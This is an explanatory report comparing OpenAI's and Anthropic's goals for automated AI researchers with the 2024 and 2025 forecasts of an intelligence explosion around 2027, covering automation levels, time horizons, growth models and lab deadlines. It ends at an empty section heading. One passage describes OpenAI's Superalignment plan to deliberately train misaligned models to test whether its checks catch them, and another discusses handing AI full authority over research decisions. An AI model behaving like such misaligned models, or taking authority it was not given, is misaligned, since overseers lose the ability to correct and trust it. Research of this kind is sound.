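# Frontier labs' targets for automated AI researchers compared with forecasts of an intelligence explosion in 2027

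## What is an automated AI researcher?

An automated AI researcher is an AI system that carries out AI research projects with little human help. No lab claims to have built one, but several are trying. The idea gets so much attention because such a system would work on building better AI, so each advance might speed up the next. Two widely read forecasts, from 2024 and 2025, put the start of this process at around 2027.

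Descriptions of automated AI researchers differ in how much human involvement they allow. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, describes its goal in *Research acceleration* (2026) as a researcher that works under human supervision. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. A lab could have a supervised researcher and still be a long way from a system that builds its successor alone.

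### How a lab makes a model

AI R&D is the research and engineering that produces new AI models. A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. Its training starts with pre-training, in which a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast body of writing. In post-training, the model learns to follow instructions and solve problems, often by attempting tasks that a program can check and learning from the successful attempts. Training is messier in practice, and much of a lab's work happens outside training.

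Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, attempted to list that labour in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). The title refers to O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 US occupations that economists use to study automation. The O\*NET entry nearest to an AI researcher is too vague to be much use. For example, one of its tasks is, roughly, to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software. Epoch AI's list has more than sixty tasks in six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate.

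Suppose a lab wants its next model to be better at finding bugs in software. Someone first has to decide what to try and how much computing power to give it, such as whether to scale up a new post-training recipe that looked good in a small test. In the design phase, that choice becomes a plan, such as a specification for an experiment that compares the new recipe with the old one. In the build phase, engineers write the code and assemble the data, perhaps ten thousand broken programs with tests that show whether a repair works.

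Researchers then run the experiment. The longest training runs can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Somebody has to watch the run for problems and fix them. Analysing the result might mean finding out why the new model did badly on one benchmark (a standard set of test problems). Finally, they report the result, perhaps in a memo to the people who will decide what to try next.

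Epoch AI warns that this list describes how people work now. AI systems may not need to write each other memos, and they might make progress in ways very different from how human labs do.

### Six levels of automation

Epoch AI also rates each task from 0 to 5 by how much of it current AI automates. Anthropic has since adopted the scale, and the ratings are now labelled AL0 to AL5, for "automation level". The table applies all six levels to one task, finding out why a training run crashed. The right-hand column is an illustration, not Epoch AI's wording.

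| Level | What the rating means | A training run has crashed |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | AI adds nothing | An engineer reads the logs, forms a theory and tests it by hand |
| AL1 | AI is occasionally convenient, but the work goes on as before | The engineer asks a chatbot what an obscure error message means |
| AL2 | AI assists: it speeds up parts of the task, while a person drives and reviews everything | AI writes a script to search the logs of a thousand machines; the engineer decides what to search for and checks the script |
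| AL3 | AI collaborates: it does large chunks under close direction | The engineer names three suspects; AI tests each one and reports back; the engineer pieces together the diagnosis |
| AL4 | AI leads: it does most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises and approves | The engineer asks AI to find the cause and fix it, looks in now and then, and approves the fix |
| AL5 | AI works alone, with little or no human involvement | AI notices the crash, finds the cause, tests a fix and restarts the run |

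Anthropic describes a real case of this kind. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer asked Claude to investigate, giving it little more than some text and access to the computing cluster. Claude tried one setting at a time until it had traced the problem to a single debugging flag, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that the work would normally have taken two to three days. The case looks like AL4 on the rubric, because Claude did nearly all of the diagnosis but a person had spotted the problem and handed it over.

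The top level, AL5, has a looser and a stricter reading. Epoch AI's rubric allows "little" human involvement. In Mint's account of Anthropic's version, no human is in the loop, and the AI chooses the problem, finds the solution and deploys it. Reaching AL5 therefore depends partly on what the AI is permitted to do. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, makes the same point about a whole laboratory. Under its definition, the transfer of AI R&D to AI is complete only when AI agents have both the ability and the authority to do the work, review it and make the decisions.

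Epoch AI also acknowledges that the ratings are subjective. They apply to individual tasks, not whole labs, so one lab can be at AL4 for dealing with crashed runs and at AL1 for choosing next year's research programme. Any single figure for how automated a lab is has to average across these tasks.

### Measuring the models and the people who use them

Forecasters had little direct evidence on how much of AI R&D was automated, so they extrapolated things that are easier to measure, such as effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Effective compute measures what goes into a model, so forecasters still have to guess how much of it is needed to produce a model that can do a researcher's work.

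Another measure is the time horizon, devised by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR hired programmers to do a set of tasks and timed them. One task, which took people about eight hours, was to speed up a Python program for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for graphics chips. A model's 50% time horizon is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Its 80% horizon is shorter because it requires the model to succeed 80% of the time. Neither figure measures how long a model can keep working, though people often read them that way. A model with an eight-hour horizon might finish an eight-hour task in twenty minutes, or it might fail after five minutes.

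Epoch AI objects that the tasks METR uses to measure time horizons leave out much of what makes research hard. They include work like fine-tuning a small, old language model, but not coordinating five projects across a million lines of code with no clear test of success.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. A single benchmark stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right, but a combined index can keep rising. Epoch AI gives o1, an OpenAI model from December 2024, a score of 142.67, with a 90% interval from 140.92 to 143.72, so a gap of about a point between two models may not reflect a real difference in capability.

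Unlike these figures, uplift measures how much more a person or lab produces with AI than without it. The simplest way to estimate it is to ask people. Anthropic, for instance, asked research staff to compare their output using its latest model with what they would have produced without AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. It expected the true uplift to be somewhat lower than staff reported, citing METR's research showing that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

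### Research taste, self-improvement and explosion

Research taste is the judgement to choose promising problems, trust the right results and drop dead ends. Anthropic says people still have the advantage here, and whether that advantage matters is one of the main disagreements in this subject. If good choices drive progress, an AI that only carries out the work is a very fast assistant. Anthropic counters that paradigm-changing ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress in between is incremental work that AI is already good at, such as scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again.

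Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the process in which AI helps to build better AI. In "full" RSI, a system designs and builds its successor without human involvement. Pistillo and colleagues note that a weaker kind can occur while people remain involved. A company can therefore report progress towards RSI while its staff still choose every research priority.

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems doing the work of improving AI. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could outdo any human at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. He argued that such a machine could design even better machines, and that the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

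Chan and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic and academics such as Geoffrey Hinton, use the term for an AI-driven speed-up that compresses years of advances into months or less. They concentrate on software because a lab can use a better model for research almost at once, whereas better chips need factories. Better AI amounts to a larger and faster research workforce, which produces better AI, and the cycle repeats. Four frictions slow this cycle: ideas get harder to find, experiments need computing power and data, some tasks resist automation, and some processes, such as long training runs, inherently take time.

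A short piece of algebra shows what the first friction does. Chan and colleagues write the growth of software quality $A$ as

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

where $E$ is research effort, $\lambda$ measures how much extra effort helps and $\beta$ how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research. Then a doubling of $A$ gives the lab twice as many effective researchers, so $E$ grows in proportion to $A$, and the growth rate of $A$ becomes proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. That rate rises as $A$ rises only if $\lambda$ is bigger than $\beta$, or equivalently if the ratio $r = \lambda/\beta$ is above 1. At exactly 1, progress continues at a steady rate. Below 1 it fades, even in a lab with no human researchers left.

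Estimates of $r$ are uncertain. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI, but the 90% intervals for two of them extend below 1. The model also leaves out shortages of computing power and data, so an $r$ above 1 wouldn't guarantee an intelligence explosion. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect in advance and also hard to rule out.

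### Much of the work, all of the work, and faster progress

People arguing publicly about automated research tend to conflate three claims that need different evidence: that AI does much of the work of AI R&D, that AI does all of it, and that AI progress accelerates. The share of code that AI writes is relevant to whether AI does much of the work. To show that AI does all of it, a lab would need AL5 on every task that still matters, including making decisions. Acceleration should appear as a steeper trend in model capabilities.

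AI can do much of the work of AI research without speeding up progress. Imagine that a lab needs 100 days to find one useful improvement to its model. It spends 60 days waiting for experiments to finish on its chips, 30 days writing and debugging code, and 10 days deciding what to try and judging the results. If AI takes over the coding and does it in 3 days, the lab needs 73 days instead of 100. AI now does three-quarters of the work that people used to do, and does it ten times as fast, but the lab finds the improvement only about 1.4 times as fast. If the next improvement is also about 1.4 times as hard to find, it will take 100 days again, and outsiders will see no change in how fast the lab's models improve.

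The example assumes that the 60 days of waiting never shrink. In practice, AI might find ways to learn the same thing from smaller experiments. But such bottlenecks do occur. In computer science, Amdahl's law states that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit how much faster the whole can get. Anthropic reports that once Claude was writing much of the company's code, human review of that code became a new bottleneck.

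The amount of code AI writes can also be a misleading measure of productivity. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, guessed that engineers might be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very little value.

Speeding up labour doesn't speed up research progress by the same factor. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* defines a fivefold acceleration of labour as help worth as much to an AI company as having its employees work five times faster, and adds that research need not then go five times faster. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that labour must be roughly five times faster to double overall progress. Anthropic, which the post quotes, thinks a doubling would take about ten times the uplift it observes.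 People who agree on how much AI speeds up a lab's labour can therefore still disagree about how much faster progress will be.

Epoch AI points out that, on some definitions, an intelligence explosion could begin well before full automation, because AI would already be helping researchers substantially.

### Key dates

- June 2024: Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, publishes *Situational Awareness*, an essay that forecasts automated AI research by about 2027.
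- April 2025: Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors publish *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then AI research itself.
- October 2025: Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sets targets of an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028, as eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* recounts.
- September 2026: OpenAI announces that, by its own measurements, it has its research intern.
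- March 2028: OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher.

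## What did the forecasts of 2024 and 2025 say would happen in 2027?

*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) forecast that AI would be able to do an AI researcher's job by the end of 2027. Millions of copies would then do AI research, and within about a year they would make as much progress on algorithms as people make in a decade. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander et al., 2025), published ten months later, described a similar outcome in a month-by-month story. Both forecasts treat superintelligence, meaning AI vastly smarter than people, as likely or plausible before 2030, but they describe different paths to it.

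Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team until OpenAI fired him in April 2024. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports his explanation that he had asked outside experts for feedback on a safety document and OpenAI treated this as a leak. He launched an investment fund for artificial general intelligence (AGI) alongside the essay, so he had a financial interest in the forecast. He writes that the essay draws only on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip, so readers can check most of the sums themselves.

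### From GPT-4 to an AI researcher

The first chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, begins by comparing OpenAI's models to children of different ages. Aschenbrenner likens GPT-2, from 2019, to a preschooler because it could string a few plausible sentences together. He likens GPT-3, from 2020, to a primary school pupil, and GPT-4, from 2023, to a bright high-school student who can write code and work through difficult maths problems. He admits the comparison is flawed. He then works out what produced the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and whether another four years of the same would produce a second jump as big.

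He does this by counting orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute, which combines computing power and the efficiency of algorithms. One OOM is a factor of ten. Computing power and algorithmic efficiency have each grown by about half an OOM, or a factor of about three, a year.

Computing power has grown mainly because companies spend more on it, and partly because chips have become more specialised. Efficiency has grown because researchers find ways to reach the same performance with less computation. For image recognition, the computation needed for a given performance fell by a factor of about three each year between 2012 and 2021. Epoch AI's estimate for language models is similar but has wider error bars, and it misses some recent gains because the leading labs have stopped publishing them.

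Over four years, the two trends give

$$(0.5 + 0.5) \times 4 = 4 \text{ OOMs}$$

or 10,000 times GPT-4's effective compute by the end of 2027. Aschenbrenner's best guess is higher, at about 5 OOMs, or 100,000 times, within a range of 3 to 6. The range is easy to reconstruct. He thinks 2 more OOMs of physical computing power are very likely by the end of 2027, from a cluster of chips costing tens of billions of dollars, and that nearly 3 are plausible, from a cluster costing 100 billion dollars or more. He expects 1 to 3 OOMs from algorithms, with a best guess of 2. A total of 5 therefore needs roughly the 100-billion-dollar cluster, or else faster progress on algorithms than the trend implies. (Alternatively, one could start the clock in 2022, when OpenAI says it finished pre-training GPT-4. That gives five years instead of four, and the trends alone then reach 5 OOMs.)

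The extra factor of ten matters because he puts the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 at 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude, so five more would repeat that jump and four would fall short of it. Both would still be very large gains. If GPT-4 took three months to train, a lab with five orders of magnitude (100,000 times) more effective compute could train an equally good model in a little over a minute.

The forecast also depends on models doing more than answering questions. Aschenbrenner uses "unhobbling" to mean removing an obvious limitation that stops a model from using abilities it already has. Early chatbots, for instance, had to answer hard maths problems immediately. Letting a model write out its working first could help as much on maths and reasoning problems as a tenfold increase in effective compute. The software around a model can also improve its results. GPT-4 alone solved about 2% of the real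 software-engineering problems in SWE-bench, but 14% to 23% inside Devin, a program that turns a model into a coding agent.

By 2027 he expects these improvements to have turned chatbots into something like colleagues. A model would have to absorb a company's documents and conversations, as a new recruit does over the first month, use a computer the way a person does, and think for much longer. He assumes that a person thinks at about 100 tokens (words or parts of words) a minute. At that rate, the few hundred tokens that GPT-4 could use coherently equal a few minutes of thought, while a million tokens would equal 10,000 minutes, or about a month of 40-hour weeks. The result would be a "drop-in remote worker" that could take on a large project and deliver the finished work weeks later.

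The trends give an estimate of how much effective compute a lab will have, but no formula converts OOMs into the ability to do a job. Aschenbrenner argues by analogy that if one jump took models from preschooler to high-school student, another should take them to expert, which would be enough for a researcher's job. Unhobbling has to supply the ability to work independently, and he calls it the hardest part to quantify. He describes AGI by 2027 as "strikingly plausible" and warns that the error bars are large, though elsewhere he writes without qualification that "we are on course for AGI by 2027".

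Aschenbrenner is especially concerned that labs are running out of text, which threatens the trend. Meta had already trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, and a large public copy of the internet holds only about 30 trillion once duplicates are removed. Training on the same text again helps only up to a point. He guesses that labs will get round the shortage by having models practise, much as AlphaGo became superhuman at Go by playing millions of games against itself. But he still sees "a very real chance" that progress stalls.

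Aschenbrenner expects progress through the orders of magnitude (OOMs) to be several times slower from the early 2030s. Much of the growth in computing power comes from spending, and companies can't keep multiplying their spending once a cluster costs hundreds of billions of dollars or more. If the current growth doesn't produce AGI within five to ten years, he thinks it might be a long way off. AGI arriving a year or two later than he forecast would be consistent with his reasoning, but a ten-year delay would suggest that it needs many more OOMs than he thought.

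### When the automated researcher arrives

Aschenbrenner counts a system as AGI if it could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, so AGI and the automated researcher have the same date in his main forecast. His second chapter, *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, says that simple extrapolation could easily take AI to the level of the best human researchers, or beyond, by the end of 2027. He expected AI equivalents of junior software-engineering interns first, within "the next couple years", or by about 2026.

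The second chapter also has a slower timetable. Aschenbrenner in practice expects the last part of a researcher's job to take longer to automate, because AI could code better than the best engineers and still have blind spots elsewhere. On this timetable, a nearly automated engineer makes work 1.5 to 2 times as fast in 2026 or 2027. In 2027 or 2028, nearly automated researchers can do more than 90% of the job, and progress is at least three times as fast. They quickly help remove their own remaining limitations, which completes the automation. In 2028 or 2029, progress reaches at least ten times its old pace, and superintelligence follows. A shorter summary in the same chapter puts the tenfold speed-up in 2028.

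The essay forecasts an automated researcher in 2027 if the whole job becomes automatable at once, and in about 2028 if the last tenth of the job takes longer. The later date is close to OpenAI's target of March 2028, but the two systems are not quite the same. OpenAI is aiming for a researcher that works under human supervision, while the essay's slower timetable ends with one that needs no supervision.

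### A hundred million copies

A lab that has one automated researcher can run as many copies as its chips allow. *Situational Awareness* estimates the number from the price of running GPT-4 Turbo, a version of GPT-4, which was about 3 cents per thousand tokens. One dollar therefore buys about 33,000 tokens. Aschenbrenner assumes that a lab will have tens of millions of chips, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's A100, and that each costs about a dollar an hour. For his sum to work, "tens of millions" has to mean about 30 million:

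$$30{,}000{,}000 \times 33{,}000 \approx 1{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000 \text{ tokens an hour}$$

A person thinking at 100 tokens a minute produces 6,000 tokens an hour. A trillion tokens an hour therefore matches the thinking of about 170 million people, which Aschenbrenner rounds to 200 million. He sets aside half the chips for experiments, which leaves the equivalent of 100 million researchers working day and night.

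All of these inputs are rough estimates. With 10 million chips, the result falls to a little under 30 million researchers, and if useful research takes ten times as many tokens per hour of human work, it falls to about 3 million. Aschenbrenner says the exact number doesn't matter much, and he seems right, since even 3 million would be roughly ten thousand times the few hundred researchers and engineers at a leading lab in 2024.

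He also expects the copies to think much faster than people. He uses Jacob Steinhardt's estimate that a lab can replace $k^3$ copies of a model with one copy that runs $k^2$ times as fast. If models already run at five times human speed and $k = 5$, the lab can replace 125 copies with one that is 25 times as fast, or about 125 times human speed. From this, Aschenbrenner concludes that a lab could run about a million researchers at 100 times human speed.

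His figure of a million copies looks too high given his own inputs. If each copy works at five times human speed, 20 million copies do the work of 100 million people, and trading copies for speed leaves 160,000. Those 160,000 would still do the work of 20 million people, so the slip doesn't weaken his argument.

Better algorithms could make the copies faster still. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, released about a year after the original GPT-4, ran about ten times as fast with similar results on reasoning tests. Aschenbrenner expects the automated researchers to look for gains like this first, which is how he gets to 100 million researchers at 100 times human speed. A company could also teach one AI researcher and then copy it, instead of training each one as it does with new employees. Every copy could know the result of every experiment the lab had ever run.

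The next step in the forecast is a decade of algorithmic progress in one year. At half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year, human researchers need ten years to make 5 OOMs of progress. If automated researchers make progress ten times as fast, they need one year. That would be another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, starting from a system that already matches expert researchers.

Aschenbrenner argues that if research effort rises about a millionfold, it is cautious to expect progress to speed up tenfold. He doesn't calculate the tenfold figure from the number of copies. How cautious the estimate is depends on what else limits research.

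### What could slow the copies down

*Situational Awareness* lists several bottlenecks, and Aschenbrenner considers computing power for experiments the most important. A million times as many researchers wouldn't have a million times as many chips, so they might spend their time waiting for experiments to finish. He thinks they would still get at least ten times as much out of the chips they had.

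His reasons come mostly from how people do research now. Researchers usually test ideas on small models and then extrapolate, and some of the best ideas needed very little computing power. The first Transformer, the design behind today's language models, took eight chips and a few days to train. Automated researchers could also use less computation per project. Colleagues at AI labs told him that avoiding silly bugs and running only the most informative experiments would cut the computation on most projects by a factor of 3 to 10. Automated researchers might also learn to predict results without running the experiments. An intern at a frontier lab told him about suggesting many experiments to a senior researcher, who kept rejecting them, saying the outcome was already obvious.

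This is fairly thin evidence for a tenfold gain, because the savings are guesses from conversations and only the top of the range reaches ten. Aschenbrenner can reply that the gains multiply, since each improvement in efficiency also frees chips for more experiments, but he has no data on the size of this effect. Long training runs are another limit. He suggests a lab could do only a handful during the year, or give up 1 of its 5 orders of magnitude to finish a run in days instead of months.

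James Bradbury, a friend of Aschenbrenner's, objected that extra researchers may not speed up progress much without more computing power. Universities have at least tens of thousands of machine-learning researchers, yet perhaps a thousand people across the labs do most of the work on frontier algorithms. Bradbury thinks the academics contribute so little because they don't have enough computing power.

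Aschenbrenner replies that only a few thousand of the academics are comparable to lab researchers, and that until recently most of them weren't working on large language models. They also lack the labs' accumulated knowledge of training frontier models, and they can't copy themselves or work at 100 times human speed. As a counterexample, he cites a rumour that Google DeepMind had far more computing power for experiments than OpenAI but didn't pull far ahead on algorithms. These points are reasonable, but they don't refute Bradbury, because the academics lacked both chips and inside knowledge and we can't tell from their record which shortage held them back.

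Aschenbrenner accepts that the work AI can't yet do would be another bottleneck, and that AI which only assists researchers would speed up progress relatively little. But he thinks AI research can be fully automated, because reading papers, thinking of questions, running experiments and interpreting results can all be done on a computer, without robots. He also notes that several famous breakthroughs were very simple, such as adding a layer's input back to its output. His best guess is that the tasks that are hardest to automate will cause a delay of a couple of years.

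Because ideas get harder to find, 100 million automated researchers might only sustain the current pace of progress. Aschenbrenner thinks that would be a strange coincidence, because the increase in effort would be far greater than progress has needed so far. He estimates that algorithms improved about 100-fold in four years, while research effort at a leading lab grew perhaps tenfold, from tens of people to hundreds. Keeping up the pace for another four years might take thousands of people, far fewer than 100 million.

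The same figures bear on whether an explosion could sustain itself. In the growth equation that Chan and colleagues use, progress accelerates when the ratio $r$ is above 1. Under steady growth, $r$ is the OOMs of progress divided by the OOMs of extra effort. Aschenbrenner's figures give

$$r \approx \frac{\log_{10} 100}{\log_{10} 10} = \frac{2}{1} = 2$$

which is a little above the central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 that Chan and colleagues cite. There is a catch. By his own trend, the computing power in leading training runs also grew about 100 times in those four years. If labs' chips for experiments grew in the same way, they probably deserve some of the credit for the better algorithms, and the return to research effort alone would be lower than 2.

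Aschenbrenner argues that 100 million researchers could produce several orders of magnitude (OOMs) of progress even if the intelligence explosion then died down. Similarly, if a country raised its spending on science from 1% to 20% of GDP, economic growth could be much faster for decades before returning to its old rate. He accepts that progress must stop somewhere. An improvement of 25 OOMs would mean training a model like GPT-4 with about ten arithmetic operations, which is absurd, but 5 OOMs is only as much progress as another decade at the old pace would bring.

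Within two months, an outside critic, Kannegieter (2024), responded in *AI Timelines and National Security* that the case for imminent AGI rests on assumptions that need further scrutiny. Kannegieter defines AGI as AI that performs complex knowledge work at or above human level. Aschenbrenner's claim about AGI is as broad, since he expects it to automate almost every job that people can do remotely. But his intelligence explosion requires much less, because AI could automate AI research even if it struggled with legal work for years. Scrutiny is more likely to weaken the forecast if it focuses on the assumptions that research itself depends on, such as the supply of data, the unhobbling of chatbots and the tenfold gain from a fixed number of chips.

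### *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in April 2025, follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, which trains a series of models named Agent-0, Agent-1 and so on, and sets out to make them good at AI research. They wrote it by repeatedly asking what would happen next, with help from interviews and extrapolated trends, and they say much of it is guesswork. Scott Alexander, one of the five, subtitled his blog post *Introducing AI 2027* "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". The group has since revised its dates.

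AI 2027 measures AI's effect on research with a progress multiplier, which compares how fast OpenBrain improves its algorithms with how fast it would without AI assistants. With a multiplier of 1.5, the company makes three months' progress in two months.

In the AI 2027 scenario, AI makes algorithmic progress at OpenBrain, a fictional lab, 1.5 times as fast by early 2026. Agent-1 codes quickly when given a well-specified problem, but it needs careful management. By January 2027, Agent-2 has raised the multiplier to 3. It is almost as good as the top human experts at designing and implementing experiments, but its research taste only matches that of a scientist at the 25th percentile of OpenBrain's staff, so each human researcher now manages a team of AIs.

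In March 2027 Agent-3 becomes a superhuman coder. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which together match 50,000 copies of the best human coder working at 30 times normal speed. Yet the multiplier on algorithmic progress rises only to 4, because coding is no longer what holds the company back. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of past AI progress to algorithms and the other half to more computing power, so a multiplier of 4 makes AI progress as a whole only about twice as fast.

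OpenBrain uses its coders to build training exercises for the skills that Agent-3 lacks. It gives a thousand copies a few hundred chips and a research problem, and scores them on how impressive their results are. By June most of the human staff can no longer contribute usefully, though the best researchers still add some taste and planning. The multiplier is 25 in August. In September OpenBrain gets Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher, and runs 300,000 copies of it at about 50 times human speed. The multiplier reaches 50, which means roughly a year of algorithmic progress every week.

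According to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI 2027* places the superhuman coder, the superhuman AI researcher and superintelligence within months of one another in 2027, with large uncertainty. Algorithmic progress could not continue at 50 times its normal speed for long. At the normal rate of half an order of magnitude a year, a 50-fold speedup would produce 25 orders of magnitude in one year, which Aschenbrenner considers impossible. *AI 2027* likewise says that OpenBrain will soon reach the limits of Agent-4's design.

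The two forecasts differ mainly in what produces the automated researcher. In Aschenbrenner's main forecast, human researchers and bigger clusters continue the trends of the past decade until models can do the job, and AI speeds up the process only after that. *AI 2027* depends on AI speeding up research before it can automate the job. Agent-1 speeds up the work that produces Agent-2, Agent-2 does much of the research behind Agent-3, and these speed-ups allow the superhuman researcher to arrive in September. If AI were contributing less in 2026 than the scenario assumes, the later milestones should slip too. A smaller contribution from AI would weaken Aschenbrenner's main forecast much less, although it would count against his slower timetable, which also has AI speeding up work by 2026 or 2027.

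The forecasts also differ on how much extra labour speeds up progress. OpenBrain's 300,000 copies, running at 50 times human speed, are equivalent to 15 million researchers and speed up algorithmic progress 50-fold. Aschenbrenner claims a tenfold speed-up from 100 million, though he thinks the true figure could be higher. Both forecasts treat computing power for experiments as a serious constraint, but they make different assumptions about how well a superhuman researcher could work around it, and no such researcher existed to test either one.

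### Claims to check against events

Outsiders can estimate computing power from chips and spending, and they can test a released model's capabilities. It is harder for them to check how much AI speeds up a lab's research, because they would need to know how fast the same lab would work without AI. The table covers the claims with the clearest dates.

| Forecast | Date | Capability | Autonomy | Effect on the pace of progress |
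|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, main forecast | End of 2027 | About 100,000 times GPT-4's effective compute; AI does the work of an AI researcher | AI works independently on projects for weeks | A decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less, once automation is complete |
| Aschenbrenner, slower timetable | 2026 or 2027 | Nearly automated engineer, with blind spots | People still do or supervise part of the work | Work goes 1.5 to 2 times as fast |
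| Aschenbrenner, slower timetable | 2027 or 2028 | Nearly automated researcher | AI can do over 90% of the job | Progress at least 3 times as fast |
| Aschenbrenner, slower timetable | 2028 or 2029 | Fully automated research, then superintelligence | AI does the whole job | Progress at least 10 times as fast |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | Early 2026 | Fast coding on well-specified problems | AI needs careful management | Algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast |
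| Kokotajlo and colleagues | January 2027 | Research engineering close to the best human experts; weaker research taste | Each researcher manages a team of AIs | Algorithmic progress 3 times as fast |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | March 2027 | Superhuman coder | AI does all the coding; people manage the AIs and supply research taste | Algorithmic progress 4 times as fast; overall progress about twice as fast |
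| Kokotajlo and colleagues | September 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher | People can barely follow the work | Algorithmic progress about 50 times as fast |

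## What have the labs said they will build, and by when?

OpenAI has set March 2028 as its date for building an automated AI researcher. Anthropic's leaders have made bolder forecasts, but the company hasn't promised to build such a system by a particular date. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI haven't announced a comparable deadline.

These statements commit a lab to different degrees. A target is a date a lab plans around. A forecast is what someone expects to happen, whether or not they intend to bring it about. An aspiration is something a lab would like to do but hasn't committed to. Sorting them takes some judgement because people at labs often announce targets in the cautious language of forecasts.

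### OpenAI's first automated researcher

In July 2023 OpenAI started its Superalignment team to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, for systems much smarter than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) describes a plan to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and run it on vast amounts of computing power. Labs align models partly by having people judge the models' answers. OpenAI expected this to fail once people could no longer tell good answers from bad ones, and wanted AI to help find a replacement.

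The AI researcher would need to be trustworthy before anyone relied on its work, according to the introduction to AXRP's *24* (2023), a podcast interview with the team's co-leader Jan Leike. OpenAI proposed to train it with help from other AI systems, which would assess work that people find hard to judge. The team would then search automatically for bad behaviour and for warning signs inside the model. Finally, the team would deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its checks caught them.

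OpenAI gave the team four years and a fifth of the computing power it had already secured. It called this target incredibly ambitious and didn't guarantee success. The July 2027 deadline was for solving the alignment problem, which included persuading other experts that the solution worked. To help with that, the automated researcher would have had to be ready well before the deadline. OpenAI listed Aschenbrenner among the contributors, so he had worked towards a 2027 deadline before he published his 2027 forecast.

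The team lasted less than a year. Leike and his co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, left OpenAI in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike complained publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power, and soon joined Anthropic. The team had planned to use an AI researcher to work on alignment, and OpenAI now gives that use as one of the reasons for its 2028 target.

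### The targets of October 2025

OpenAI (2025) announced its current targets in a livestream on 28 October. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, said the company was planning for "quite capable AI research interns" by September 2026. These would use a lot of computing power to meaningfully speed up its researchers. The target for March 2028 was a system "capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects", which he also called a fully automated AI researcher.

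Pachocki said that OpenAI plans and organises its work around these dates, which makes them targets, but he added that OpenAI might be quite wrong about them. Altman called the dates "plausible" and recalled that OpenAI had set goals before and "missed them miserably". *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2025) reported that Altman repeated the dates in a post on X, where he promised a "true automated AI researcher" and warned that "we may totally fail at this goal".

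Pachocki measured progress by time horizon, which he put at about five hours for the models of October 2025. He also cited their results against the best human contestants in a programming olympiad. OpenAI later described its intern as able to do some tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. If a few days means three working days, or 24 hours, the task length had to grow almost fivefold in about ten and a half months, doubling roughly every four and a half months.

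OpenAI hasn't said how long the "larger research project" in its 2028 target is, but suppose it would take a person three months, or about 500 working hours. Task length would then have to grow from 24 hours to 500 in the 18 months between the two target dates. That is a little over four doublings, or one about every four months. If task length is what matters, the second target therefore requires only slightly faster growth than the first. Longer projects also require more research taste, which this rough estimate leaves out.

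OpenAI expected the growth to come partly from better algorithms and partly from letting models think for longer. Pachocki argued that people should be willing to use entire data centres for problems as important as scientific breakthroughs. In his post, Altman wrote that the research intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that labs use to train and run models, but he gave no hardware figure for the 2028 researcher.

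Aschenbrenner assumed computing power equal to about 30 million A100s, an older chip. If OpenAI used 300,000 GPUs and each did the work of ten A100s, it would have the equivalent of 3 million, a tenth of that. The number of GPUs is also a poor guide to the number of interns, because one intern that thinks for a long time about a hard problem might use as many chips as thousands of quicker ones.

By October 2025, OpenAI had committed to a little over 30 gigawatts of data centres, at a total cost of about $1.4 trillion over many years. Altman also said he hoped to add one gigawatt every week, at about $20 billion each over the equipment's five-year life. At that rate, OpenAI would match all its existing commitments in about seven months. He said OpenAI was not yet committing to this and would first need a lot more revenue and cheaper construction.

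### How OpenAI's definitions changed

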